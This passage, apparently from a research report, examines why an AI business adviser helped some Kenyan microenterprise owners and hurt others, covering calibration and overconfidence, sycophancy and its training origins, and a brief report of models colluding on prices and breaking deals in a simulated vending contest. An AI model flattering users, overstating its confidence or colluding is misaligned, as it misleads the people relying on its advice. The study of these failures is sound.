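| 0.8 | +5.4% | +1.6% |

A longer list greatly helps owners who can tell good suggestions from bad, but hardly helps those who can't. The column for five suggestions may be more realistic, because owners received their two dozen suggestions in several short lists about different questions.

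Owners can also act on more than one suggestion. If they carry out the three that look best out of 24, and the effects are additive, an owner with an r of 0.1 loses about 9% and an owner with an r of 0.8 gains over 10%. This is similar to the Kenyan result, but a model with this many adjustable numbers can be made to fit almost any result.

Low performers can also lose while high performers gain even if both groups judge suggestions equally well. Suppose that r is 0.4 for everyone, but the average suggestion costs low performers 8%, perhaps because they have less cash or fewer customers, and costs high performers nothing. If everyone picks the best-looking of 24 suggestions, low performers lose 3.3% and high performers gain 4.7%. The trial's income figures therefore cannot show whether low performers chose badly or had less to gain from the same choices.

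The model leaves out the owner's option of ignoring the adviser. An owner who knew that m was −4% and her r was 0.1 would expect to lose 2.8% by following the suggestion that looked best to her, so she would ignore it. She would act only if she believed that m was above about −1.2% or that her r was above 0.34. For the adviser to lower incomes on average, then, owners must overrate either the suggestions or their own ability to choose between them. The exception is when an owner knowingly accepts a loss now in the hope of earning more later. A two-month trial would record that loss as harm.

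### How good AI's own business judgement is

The quality of the suggestions depends on the AI model and how its developers set it up. In *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, a post on MAIA's website, Klinger (2024) compares the Kenyan AI adviser to a brainstorming engine because it produced many ideas and left the owner to filter them. An AI with good judgement could do some of the filtering itself.

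One way to test that judgement is to let AI run a business. Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small vending business in its office, and it sold items at a loss and gave products away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Futurism reports that in another trial, at a newspaper's offices, an AI with $1,000 to spend ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

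Newer models do better, at least in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, the highest of three models. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it.

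A simulated supermarket is closer to the shops in the Kenyan trial. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a store with 96 products to choose from, a starting budget of 30,000 and rent of 600 a day. The models set prices, ordered stock and chose suppliers for up to 180 days. Five of the seven failed to last the full 180 days, even in their best runs. GPT-5.5 lasted and finished with the most money, 24,351. It covered 108,000 in rent but lost about a fifth of its starting budget.

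A program with fixed rules finished with 131,510. The comparison is unfair to the models because the program could use data that the simulator hid from them. No human shopkeeper took the test. The models' mistakes are more informative than their totals. Across all runs, the models chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best-quality one 22% of the time, although poor quality led to returns and bad reviews. GPT-5.5 looked up all the important information before 97% of its orders and price changes, but its prices were still on average 18% away from the estimated most profitable price. An adviser that asks an owner more questions might therefore still give poor advice about prices.

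AI does much better at judging which of two business ideas will succeed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had AI models compare 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The models compared every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers turned the 870 comparisons into a ranking. They also asked 346 managers and three investors with MBAs to judge the projects. After fundraising closed, they compared the rankings with the money each project had raised.

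People's rankings had correlations of 0.04 to 0.45 with the results. Several AI models had correlations above 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. These correlations are a rough guide to r in the model above. With 24 suggestions, that model gives a loss of 3.5% when r is 0.04, a gain of 1.3% when it is 0.45 and a gain of 4.7% when it is 0.74.

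So a chatbot that ranked its own suggestions might choose better than many owners would. But a Kickstarter page describes a project in detail, while the Kenyan adviser often received only a sentence or two. Predicting which American gadget will attract backers also differs from predicting whether a discount will be profitable for a particular milk seller in Nairobi, who knows things about his customers that no model has been given.

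### Whether people can tell good suggestions from bad

Nobody appears to have directly measured how well microenterprise owners judge AI suggestions, by asking them to rank suggestions for their own firms and then testing which ones worked. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work.

*Who the Agent Rewards*, an online guide to research on AI at work, cites a June 2026 Anthropic analysis of coding sessions by about 235,000 people. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate experience. Novices may be worse at spotting faulty code, but they may also give poorer instructions or attempt different projects, so the gap is weak evidence about how well they judge the AI's output.

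The guide also reports that the Boston Consulting Group consultants, who did very well with AI on suitable tasks, had worse results on a task beyond the AI's abilities. On that task, those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse than those who did not. Many of these highly educated professionals evidently failed to recognise a bad answer. Holtz told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to complement AI, but the consultants' results suggest that general business expertise is not always enough.

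Combining human and AI judgement does not guarantee a better choice either. In the Kickstarter study, teams of people and AI did no better than the best model alone. Csaszar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which using a language model changed how people thought about a strategic decision without necessarily making their predictions more accurate.

People's views of their own ability also matter. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026) describes a study in which the workers who gained most from AI understood their own strengths and limitations, which helped them decide when to rely on it. This fits the model, in which an owner with poor discernment is not harmed if she knows her discernment is poor. A Kenyan owner had little chance to find this out, because profits vary so much from month to month.

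## Confident answers and misplaced trust

An owner who cannot judge a suggestion may go by how sure the adviser sounds. This works only if the adviser sounds surer when it is more likely to be right. Some current models come close to this when they are asked for a probability in tests, but others are badly overconfident. In experiments, people have also trusted AI answers more than was warranted.

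### What calibration means

Calibration measures how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an adviser makes 100 suggestions, labels each one 90% likely to pay off, and 60 of them do. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points. A calibrated adviser would have labelled the same suggestions 60% likely to pay off.

If a good suggestion earns the owner $10 a month and a bad one costs her $20, she should follow only suggestions with more than a two-in-three chance of working. If she trusts the 90% label, she expects to gain $7 (0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $20), but at the true rate of 60% she can expect to lose $2.

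Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The overconfident adviser scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. With 60% labels it would score 0.24, and with 50% labels 0.25, so it does worse than an adviser that treats every suggestion as a coin toss.

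An adviser can be perfectly calibrated and still be little help. If it gives every suggestion a 60% chance of being right, the owner has no way to choose between them. She would learn more if it gave half of them a 90% chance and the other half 30%, and those figures proved accurate. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

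### Why business advice is hard to check

If a chatbot gives a business owner the wrong wholesale price for flour, she finds out when she next buys some. She has no such check on advice to start a loyalty programme. Customers may take months to respond, sales fluctuate anyway, and she never sees what she would have earned without the programme.

Suppose an owner's monthly profit varies around its average with a standard deviation of 30%, and a bad suggestion lowers that average by 10%. If she compares the month before the change with the month after, she will see profit rise about 41% of the time. For the comparison to show a fall nine times out of ten, she would need about 30 months of data on each side of the change, and nothing else could change in those five years. Otis and colleagues needed hundreds of owners and a control group to detect a loss of about this size.

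The model does not learn from the mistake either, because its parameters stay fixed during the conversation. Its developer knows only what the owner reports. Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its answers, but nobody has a large collection of business suggestions labelled with their actual effect on each firm. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that this may increase overconfidence if people prefer answers that sound confident.

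### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, how likely their answers were to be right. Across six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one set, the models guessed the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die. When the guess had to fall within one year of the truth, average confidence was 34% but the real chance was under 10%. When it had to fall within 20 years, confidence was 81% and the real chance 92%.

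Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this set. Their average confidence was within a percentage point of their accuracy, while the other models' confidence was about 14 points too high.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the models did worse than that, including one of Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

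A quarter of the questions had answers that the models could not have known, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The best models mostly stated a probability of 25%, which is encouraging, because an AI adviser also lacks many facts about the owner's street. But the kiosk question was obviously missing information, and the researchers had asked for a probability. When an owner asks how to win customers from a rival, the missing information is not obvious and the owner has not asked for a probability, and a chatbot will usually just answer.

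Small models, which a charity might choose because they are cheap to run, can be far more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy in an audit that included Gemma-3-4B, which got only 16% of answers right.

A model can know more and still be less cautious. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of factual questions correctly, compared with 65% for its predecessor. But on questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 73% of the time, up from 64%. Artificial Analysis' newer version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), lists this rate as only 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. An organisation choosing a model for its adviser would need to look at both the share of correct answers and this rate.

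The worst results for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives calibration errors of 38 to 51 percentage points for the four most accurate models it lists as of May 2026. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. This favours questions that models get confidently wrong, so these errors are a poor guide to calibration on ordinary questions.

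Forecasting is closer to business advice. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for a share and asked for a forecast and a range that should contain the next month's return 80% of the time. They did this 500 times. GPT-4o's ranges contained the actual return in 69% of cases, while ranges taken straight from the past data did so in 78%. GPT-4o forecast an average return of 2.0%, but the actual average was 1.1%. Changing the instructions did little to correct this. Even so, GPT-4o was better calibrated than the finance chiefs in other researchers' surveys.

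Part of the problem may be that models can detect when an answer is likely to be wrong but don't express that doubt accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal calculations contain a well-calibrated estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, but that the confidence they state is largely separate from that estimate.

A model can also be overconfident without stating a number. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that standard measures miss much of this overconfidence, especially where a model must decide whether to act or gather more evidence. No calibration score would detect that GPT-4 suggested discounts to the Kenyan milk seller without first asking what he paid for milk.

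### How length, fluency and doubt change trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers chose questions of varying difficulty, and the models answered roughly half to two thirds of them correctly.

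With ordinary explanations, participants generally overestimated the AI models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 75–78% using the models' internal probabilities. On the scale of discernment in the earlier model of owners' choices, this is very roughly 0.2 for the participants and 0.5 for the AI. An owner in that model needed 0.34 to break even when choosing from 24 suggestions.

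In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw answers with different wording and length. They trusted answers that began "I am not sure" much less than answers that began "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am sure" the most, so showing uncertainty is a possible safeguard. But they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They would have rated a right answer higher than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time with only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

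The Kenyan adviser explained its suggestions and gave more detail on request. If owners reacted like these participants, the detail made the suggestions more convincing but did not help owners identify the good ones.

Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also had to give their own answer, and they followed the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the AI's was right 39% of the time. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to benefit from doubting the AI.

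Smooth writing may have a similar effect to length. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially for novices. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) links this to older research in which people were overconfident about material that felt easy to take in. Much of this evidence comes from students, whose exams eventually test what they learned, a check that small entrepreneurs may not have.

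### Do people overrate their own work with AI?

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from a law-school entrance test with help from ChatGPT. They got 13.0 right on average, about three more than people who worked without AI in an earlier study, but thought they had got 16.5 right. Those who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately.

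Before they began, participants predicted that they would get 16.0 right with AI and 11.6 without it, so the overestimate did not necessarily come from using ChatGPT. Most of the error was therefore an inflated expectation of what AI would do for them, which a confident tone may simply have left uncorrected.

People also misjudge what they learn from AI and how much they use it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse in a later exam without it and did not notice the decline. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI for 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%, with no sign that it saved time or effort. On easier versions of the tasks, they predicted 20% and the actual rate was 38%. A business owner who relies on a chatbot may likewise believe that she rarely uses it.

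### Executives and a share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a business decision. Nearly 300 managers and executives saw recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and forecast the price one month ahead. Half could then question ChatGPT, and the other half talked to one another. Everyone then made a second forecast.

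Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the peer group's more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues think ChatGPT's detailed, authoritative answers reassured executives, whereas peers challenged one another.

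The change in optimism is more convincing than the loss of accuracy. The experiment covered one share over one month, so the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if Nvidia's price had jumped. The evidence of overconfidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred it from forecasts with decimals, and people may have copied the style of ChatGPT's figures. Because no group made a second forecast without consulting either ChatGPT or colleagues, the comparison cannot separate the influence of ChatGPT from the benefit of talking to colleagues.

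The result still matters for microenterprises because most of their owners work alone. An owner who uses a chatbot may have no colleague to tell her that a plan sounds too good to be true.

### Who has most to lose from a confident tone

A confident tone can raise everyone's opinion of a suggestion, but it should do most damage where the owner has no knowledge of her own to set against it. Suppose an adviser predicts that a discount will raise profit by 10%, when it will really lower it by 10%. A sensible owner would combine the prediction with her own estimate:

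new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × adviser's prediction

w = a² / (a² + b²)

Here a is the typical error she expects in her own estimate and b the typical error she expects in the adviser's. The less she trusts herself and the surer the adviser sounds, the more weight the prediction gets. In this invented example, b is 20 percentage points if the adviser sounds hesitant and 5 if it sounds confident:

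| Owner | Own estimate | Typical error (a) | After hesitant advice | After confident advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows her customers | −10% | 5 points | −9% | 0% |
| Has little idea | 0% | 20 points | +5% | +9% |

If a discount is worth the trouble only when an owner expects to gain more than 6%, only one of the four cases ends in a loss, that of the owner who knows little and gets confident advice. The tone changes the knowledgeable owner's estimate more, by nine points compared with four, but her estimate started far enough below the threshold that she still avoids a loss. With a lower threshold, the owner who knows little would lose money on hesitant advice too, so a more modest tone cannot be relied on to protect someone who would believe almost anything.

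Experiments comparing stronger and weaker participants give this argument mixed support. In a 1999 study, students who scored in the bottom quarter on a test placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, which suggests that weaker owners would overrate their ability to judge advice. Fernandes and colleagues tested people who used AI, and the lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the highest-scoring group. But sorting people by their scores produces some of that difference by chance, and after the researchers modelled this, weaker participants were no more prone to overrate themselves than stronger ones.

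Weaker performers can also be right to trust AI. *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?* describes business-school exams in which low performers improved by copying a chatbot's output while high performers got worse. Misplaced trust costs an owner money only if the advice is worse than what they would have done anyway.

Other people trust AI too little. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a reluctance to use a program's advice even when it is good. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that overestimating their own competence can keep people from relying on AI when they should. It predicted that people who overrate themselves would ignore a system that is better than they are. If low performers in Kenya were overconfident, they would have dismissed the adviser and lost nothing by doing so. Up to one in seven owners in the AI group never used the adviser.

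None of these experiments tested how microenterprise owners respond to confident advice or compared first-language readers with second-language readers. Many Kenyan owners use English as a second or third language, and they might miss a hedge such as "somewhat sure" or be more impressed by polished prose.

The Kenyan trial did not measure how confident the adviser sounded or how much owners trusted it, so any link between its confidence and the loss among low performers is an inference. The closest evidence is ambiguous. Low performers sent slightly more messages than high performers, which could reflect either trust or frustration, but they were much less likely to mention AI when describing changes to their businesses.

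## Agreement with the owner's own plans

An owner who asks a chatbot about a plan is often already leaning for or against it, and the answer may depend on which way she leans. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. It makes an owner too sure of her own ideas, whereas an overconfident chatbot makes her trust its suggestions too much. Researchers have found sycophancy in every current model they tested, but they disagree about how much it changes people's decisions, and there is little evidence that it caused the loss in Kenya.

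### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. The model first learns to predict text, then learns from example conversations how to answer questions, and finally learns which answers people prefer. Researchers have mostly blamed the last stage for sycophancy.

In a common version of that stage, people compare two answers to the same question. Suppose the question is about a plan for a new shop. Answer A congratulates the owner, and answer B asks what the rent will be. If people choose A 60% of the time, the developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score, r, so that

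P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A 60% preference means that A scores about 0.41 more than B. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At the best trade-off between the two, training multiplies the odds of A over B by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise 58-fold. A chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would now congratulate the owner 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this point, and the scores also reflect accuracy and much else, but a mild preference among raters can clearly become a strong habit.

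*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

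OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Thumbs-up ratings are an especially poor measure of the quality of business advice, because an owner gives one when she reads the answer, long before she can know whether the plan made money.

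OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case does not show how much of the problem came from user ratings. Yang and colleagues tested the usual explanation more directly by running three sycophancy tests on three small models, using the versions their developers had published from each stage of training. By the end of the second stage, before any preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

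This is good evidence that preference training is not the only source. Human preferences could still contribute through the example conversations used in the second stage. OpenAI says that its own examples come from people or from existing models, and an existing model that flatters users could pass on that tendency. The three models are also far smaller than the one behind ChatGPT, and their developers did not train them on thumbs-up ratings from hundreds of millions of users.

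### How often models agree

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely because researchers measure different things. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main approaches to measurement and found that researchers were not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites one of the lower rates in this table, from a 2025 study. The last row comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026).

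| What the test counts | Models | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a right answer when the user objects | leading models, 2025 | 15% | Batista and Griffiths |
| Dropping a right answer when the user objects | three small open models | 43–68% | Yang and colleagues |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | three small open models | 92–94% | Yang and colleagues |
| Validating users, avoiding direct guidance or accepting their assumptions | three small open models | 74–87% | Yang and colleagues |
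| Share of arguments that support the user's leaning | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | 62% | Conlon and Schwardmann |

The last measure is the most relevant to an owner with a plan and has the most recent results. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which powered leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less one-sided than GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and one-sidedness has shown no clear trend since 2024. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made little difference.

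Some agreement is reasonable, because what a user says can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a way to distinguish sycophancy from changes of view that the user's information would justify. An AI adviser should become more optimistic about an owner's plan to expand if she writes that her customers queue every morning, but not just because she is excited.

### A second stall

Suppose a woman sells cooked food from a stall. Her stall brings in 40,000 shillings a month, of which 20,000 is profit, close to the averages that Otis and colleagues recorded before the Kenyan trial. She is thinking of borrowing 60,000 shillings to open a second stall by the bus station.

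She could ask neutrally whether the loan is a good idea, or she could write that she has found the perfect spot, everyone loves her food and she can't wait to start. The adviser learns almost nothing more from the second message about whether the stall will make money, so a good adviser would ask for the same facts in both cases.

It would need her margin, the new rent, the wage of an assistant to run the second stall, and the loan repayments. In this invented example, her margin is 60%, the rent is 4,000 shillings a month, the assistant's wage is 9,000 and the repayments are 6,000 a month for a year. The second stall therefore needs sales of about 31,700 shillings a month to cover these costs of 19,000. That is almost 80% of what her first stall sells after years of building up customers.

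The adviser would also have to ask how many people would buy from the new stall, and how many of them already buy from the old one:

| Monthly sales at second stall | Of which lost by first stall | Change in her total monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | +5,000 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | −1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0 | −7,000 |

In the last case, she loses more than a third of her income while she repays the loan. She should also know how many of those months her savings would cover.

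A flattering reply to the enthusiastic message might congratulate her on her ambition, mention the crowds at the bus station and the discounts for buying in bulk, and list five steps for choosing a site. All of this could be true, but she cannot tell which row of the table her result is likely to fall in unless the reply also covers the assistant's wage, the repayments and the customers the new site would take from her existing business.

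The wording of a question can also take a decision for granted. One topic in the Kenyan trial was how best to use capital when expanding a store. An adviser can answer that question well without asking whether the store should expand.

Comparing answers to the two messages is a practical test for sycophancy. *The Price of Agreement* (2026), which tested AI on financial tasks, uses a similar idea, defining sycophancy as a tendency to make mistakes that the system would have avoided if it knew nothing about the user.

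### What agreement does to people

Experiments have found the clearest effects of AI sycophancy in personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right than those who used a version that did not flatter them. Yet they trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

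Part of the reason may be that the AI's answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. An owner whose adviser never mentions the lender or the competitors could be misled in the same way.

Rathje and colleagues studied political attitudes in 2025. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary, short conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterwards, and preferred the sycophantic answers. Conlon and Schwardmann note, however, that the changes in attitude came from AI that the researchers had told to be sycophantic or the opposite, and that standard models had no effect.

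Both experiments measured what people thought or intended. An owner loses money only if she acts, and she may be more careful when taking out a loan than when giving an opinion.

### Growing surer without learning more

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a sycophantic adviser can mislead even a perfectly rational person if she wrongly believes the adviser is impartial.

Suppose the stall owner thinks that her plan has a 60% chance of paying off, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She believes that each argument from an impartial adviser has a 70% chance of favouring a good plan and a 40% chance of favouring a bad one. Each favourable argument should multiply her odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. After three of them, her odds are 8 to 1, and she is 89% sure. But if the adviser gives favourable arguments to anyone who sounds keen, she would have heard the same three about a bad plan, so she should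 still be 60% sure.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version. A user starts with some evidence, d₀, and tells the chatbot a hypothesis, h*, which she picks with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then produces new evidence, d₁, that would be typical if h* were true. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Averaged over many such users, the result is

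E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The chatbot draws its evidence from the users' own beliefs, so the evidence is exactly what they already expected to see. Their average belief in any hypothesis is therefore the same after the conversation as before it.

Individual users still change their minds. If 100 owners each think a plan has a 60% chance of working, 60 would tell the chatbot that the plan will work and 40 that it won't. After a long enough conversation, the 60 would be nearly certain of success and the 40 nearly certain of failure, although none of them would have learned anything about the plan.

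Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by telling 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asking them to work it out from further examples supplied by GPT-5.1. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the examples were chosen to fit their guess and 5.9% when GPT-5.1 behaved as it ordinarily does. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as the versions told to be sycophantic.

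The gap is large, although more people dropped out of the random version, which may have inflated its success rate. It is less clear that GPT-5.1 was being sycophantic, since it may just have continued an obvious pattern with 8, 10, 12. Among people whose chatbot had instructions to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, so one-sided examples seem to have hindered people more than praise did.

### A test with money at stake

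Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring conclusion in an experiment that was larger and closer to business. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how much to invest in a fund and how much a firm should produce when demand is uncertain. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chose either immediately or after talking with an AI for up to four minutes.

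Conversations with ordinary AI narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, even though most of the AI's arguments supported the user. The gap should have widened if sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, and 82% of the 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand expected it to. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the AI.

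A version instructed to be more sycophantic gave supporting arguments 77% of the time and left the gap about where it was without AI. So sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice but did not make matters worse. Participants also found this version slightly less useful, whereas participants in the studies of conflict and politics preferred flattery.

The researchers suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and so discount its agreement. This would contradict Batista and Griffiths' key assumption that users think the evidence is impartial. It also fits the finding that the gap narrowed less among people who used AI less than once a week, who may not have learned to discount its agreement.

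Owners of small firms may be less protected than these participants. Each task gave participants the facts they needed to decide, whereas the stall owner has to find out for herself what an assistant costs. Participants were also better educated than the average American. A narrower gap does not always mean better choices, since an adviser could lead everyone to the same mistake.

No experiment appears to have tested how a sycophantic adviser affects the plans and income of microenterprise owners. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes the research on entrepreneurs as scattered studies of separate outcomes, including overconfidence.

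### Could flattery explain the split in Kenya?

The two conversations that Otis and colleagues published in full include plenty of praise, though the study did not measure sycophancy. Three replies to the milk seller, a low performer, began with "Great choice" or "Excellent choice". The AI told the fast-food owner, a high performer, that he was on the right track and that his idea of discussing the advice with his team sounded like a great plan.

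GPT-4 praised the milk seller for picking items from lists it had written itself. He had come with a problem and no plan of his own, and many other owners also asked for ideas. Sycophancy in the usual sense is less of a concern when the owner has no plan for GPT-4 to agree with, although "Great choice" could still make a poor suggestion look better than it was.

Low and high performers asked similar questions and got similar answers, so GPT-4 probably did not flatter one group much more than the other. Equal flattery could still hurt low performers more if they brought worse plans or were less able to resist praise.

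If low performers had worse plans than high performers, the same encouragement could lead to losses among low performers and gains among high performers. But if each bad plan cost 5,000 shillings a month, praise would have to persuade about a third of all low performers to go ahead with a bad plan they would otherwise have dropped to account for their average loss of about 1,600 shillings. That seems too many, given that many owners used the adviser only lightly.

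Weaker resistance to praise explains less of the difference, because if both groups had equally bad plans and high performers were better at ignoring praise, high performers would have lost less than low performers but would not have gained. The evidence that less skilled people resist praise less is also mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic AI misled novices at problem-solving, while Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. Conlon and Schwardmann's result for infrequent users suggests that inexperience with AI weakens resistance, but in Kenya the adviser's effect did not clearly differ between weekly ChatGPT users and other owners.

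Researchers could test part of this cheaply with the chat logs. They could pick out every message in which an owner proposed a plan, have people who don't know the owner's earlier performance grade the plan, and record whether GPT-4 supported or questioned it. If low performers' plans were no worse than others', or if few owners proposed any, flattery would be a poor explanation.

A new trial could then randomly give owners either an ordinary adviser or one that points out the main costs and risks of any plan, and compare the decisions of low and high performers. Decisions are much easier to study than profit. If a fifth of owners would borrow to expand anyway, and a flattering adviser raised that share by ten percentage points among low performers only, a trial with a little over 2,000 owners would have an 80% chance of detecting that the effect differed between the two groups. Researchers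 would still have to track profits to find out whether the extra loans were a mistake.

### Encouragement for discouraged owners

Some owners need encouragement more than criticism. If a woman is too nervous to open a second stall that would earn her an extra 5,000 shillings a month, she loses that income. The personal-initiative training that did well in Togo was partly encouragement of this kind. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, accepts that praise from an AI can give emotional support in the short term, but warns that repeated praise can lead people to overlook problems.

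In the Kenyan trial, Otis and colleagues asked owners how often they felt judged when seeking business advice, and whether fear of judgement had stopped them from asking. Access to the AI adviser made no clear difference to their answers, even though asking a chatbot a foolish question might seem easier than asking a person.

An adviser can be encouraging without giving one-sided advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than how flattering the AI was. They also found no evidence that praise made people more receptive to opposing arguments. An adviser could therefore be very warm to the stall owner, provided it also asks what the assistant will cost.

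## How a poor decision becomes lost income, and for whom

An owner's loss from acting on a bad suggestion depends largely on her margin, the share of the selling price left after the direct cost of the item. A discount that raises a hairdresser's profit can wipe out the profit of a shop that sells maize flour. The effect on the owner's household depends on how much income she has to spare, and poorer owners have less.

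### How many more sales a discount needs

Suppose a shop pays 75 shillings for an item and sells it for 100, a margin of 25%. A 10% discount cuts the price to 90 shillings and the profit on each item from 25 to 15. To earn as much as before, the shop has to sell 25/15 times as many items, or 67% more. For any margin m and discount d, both as shares of the old price, sales volume must rise by

d / (m − d)

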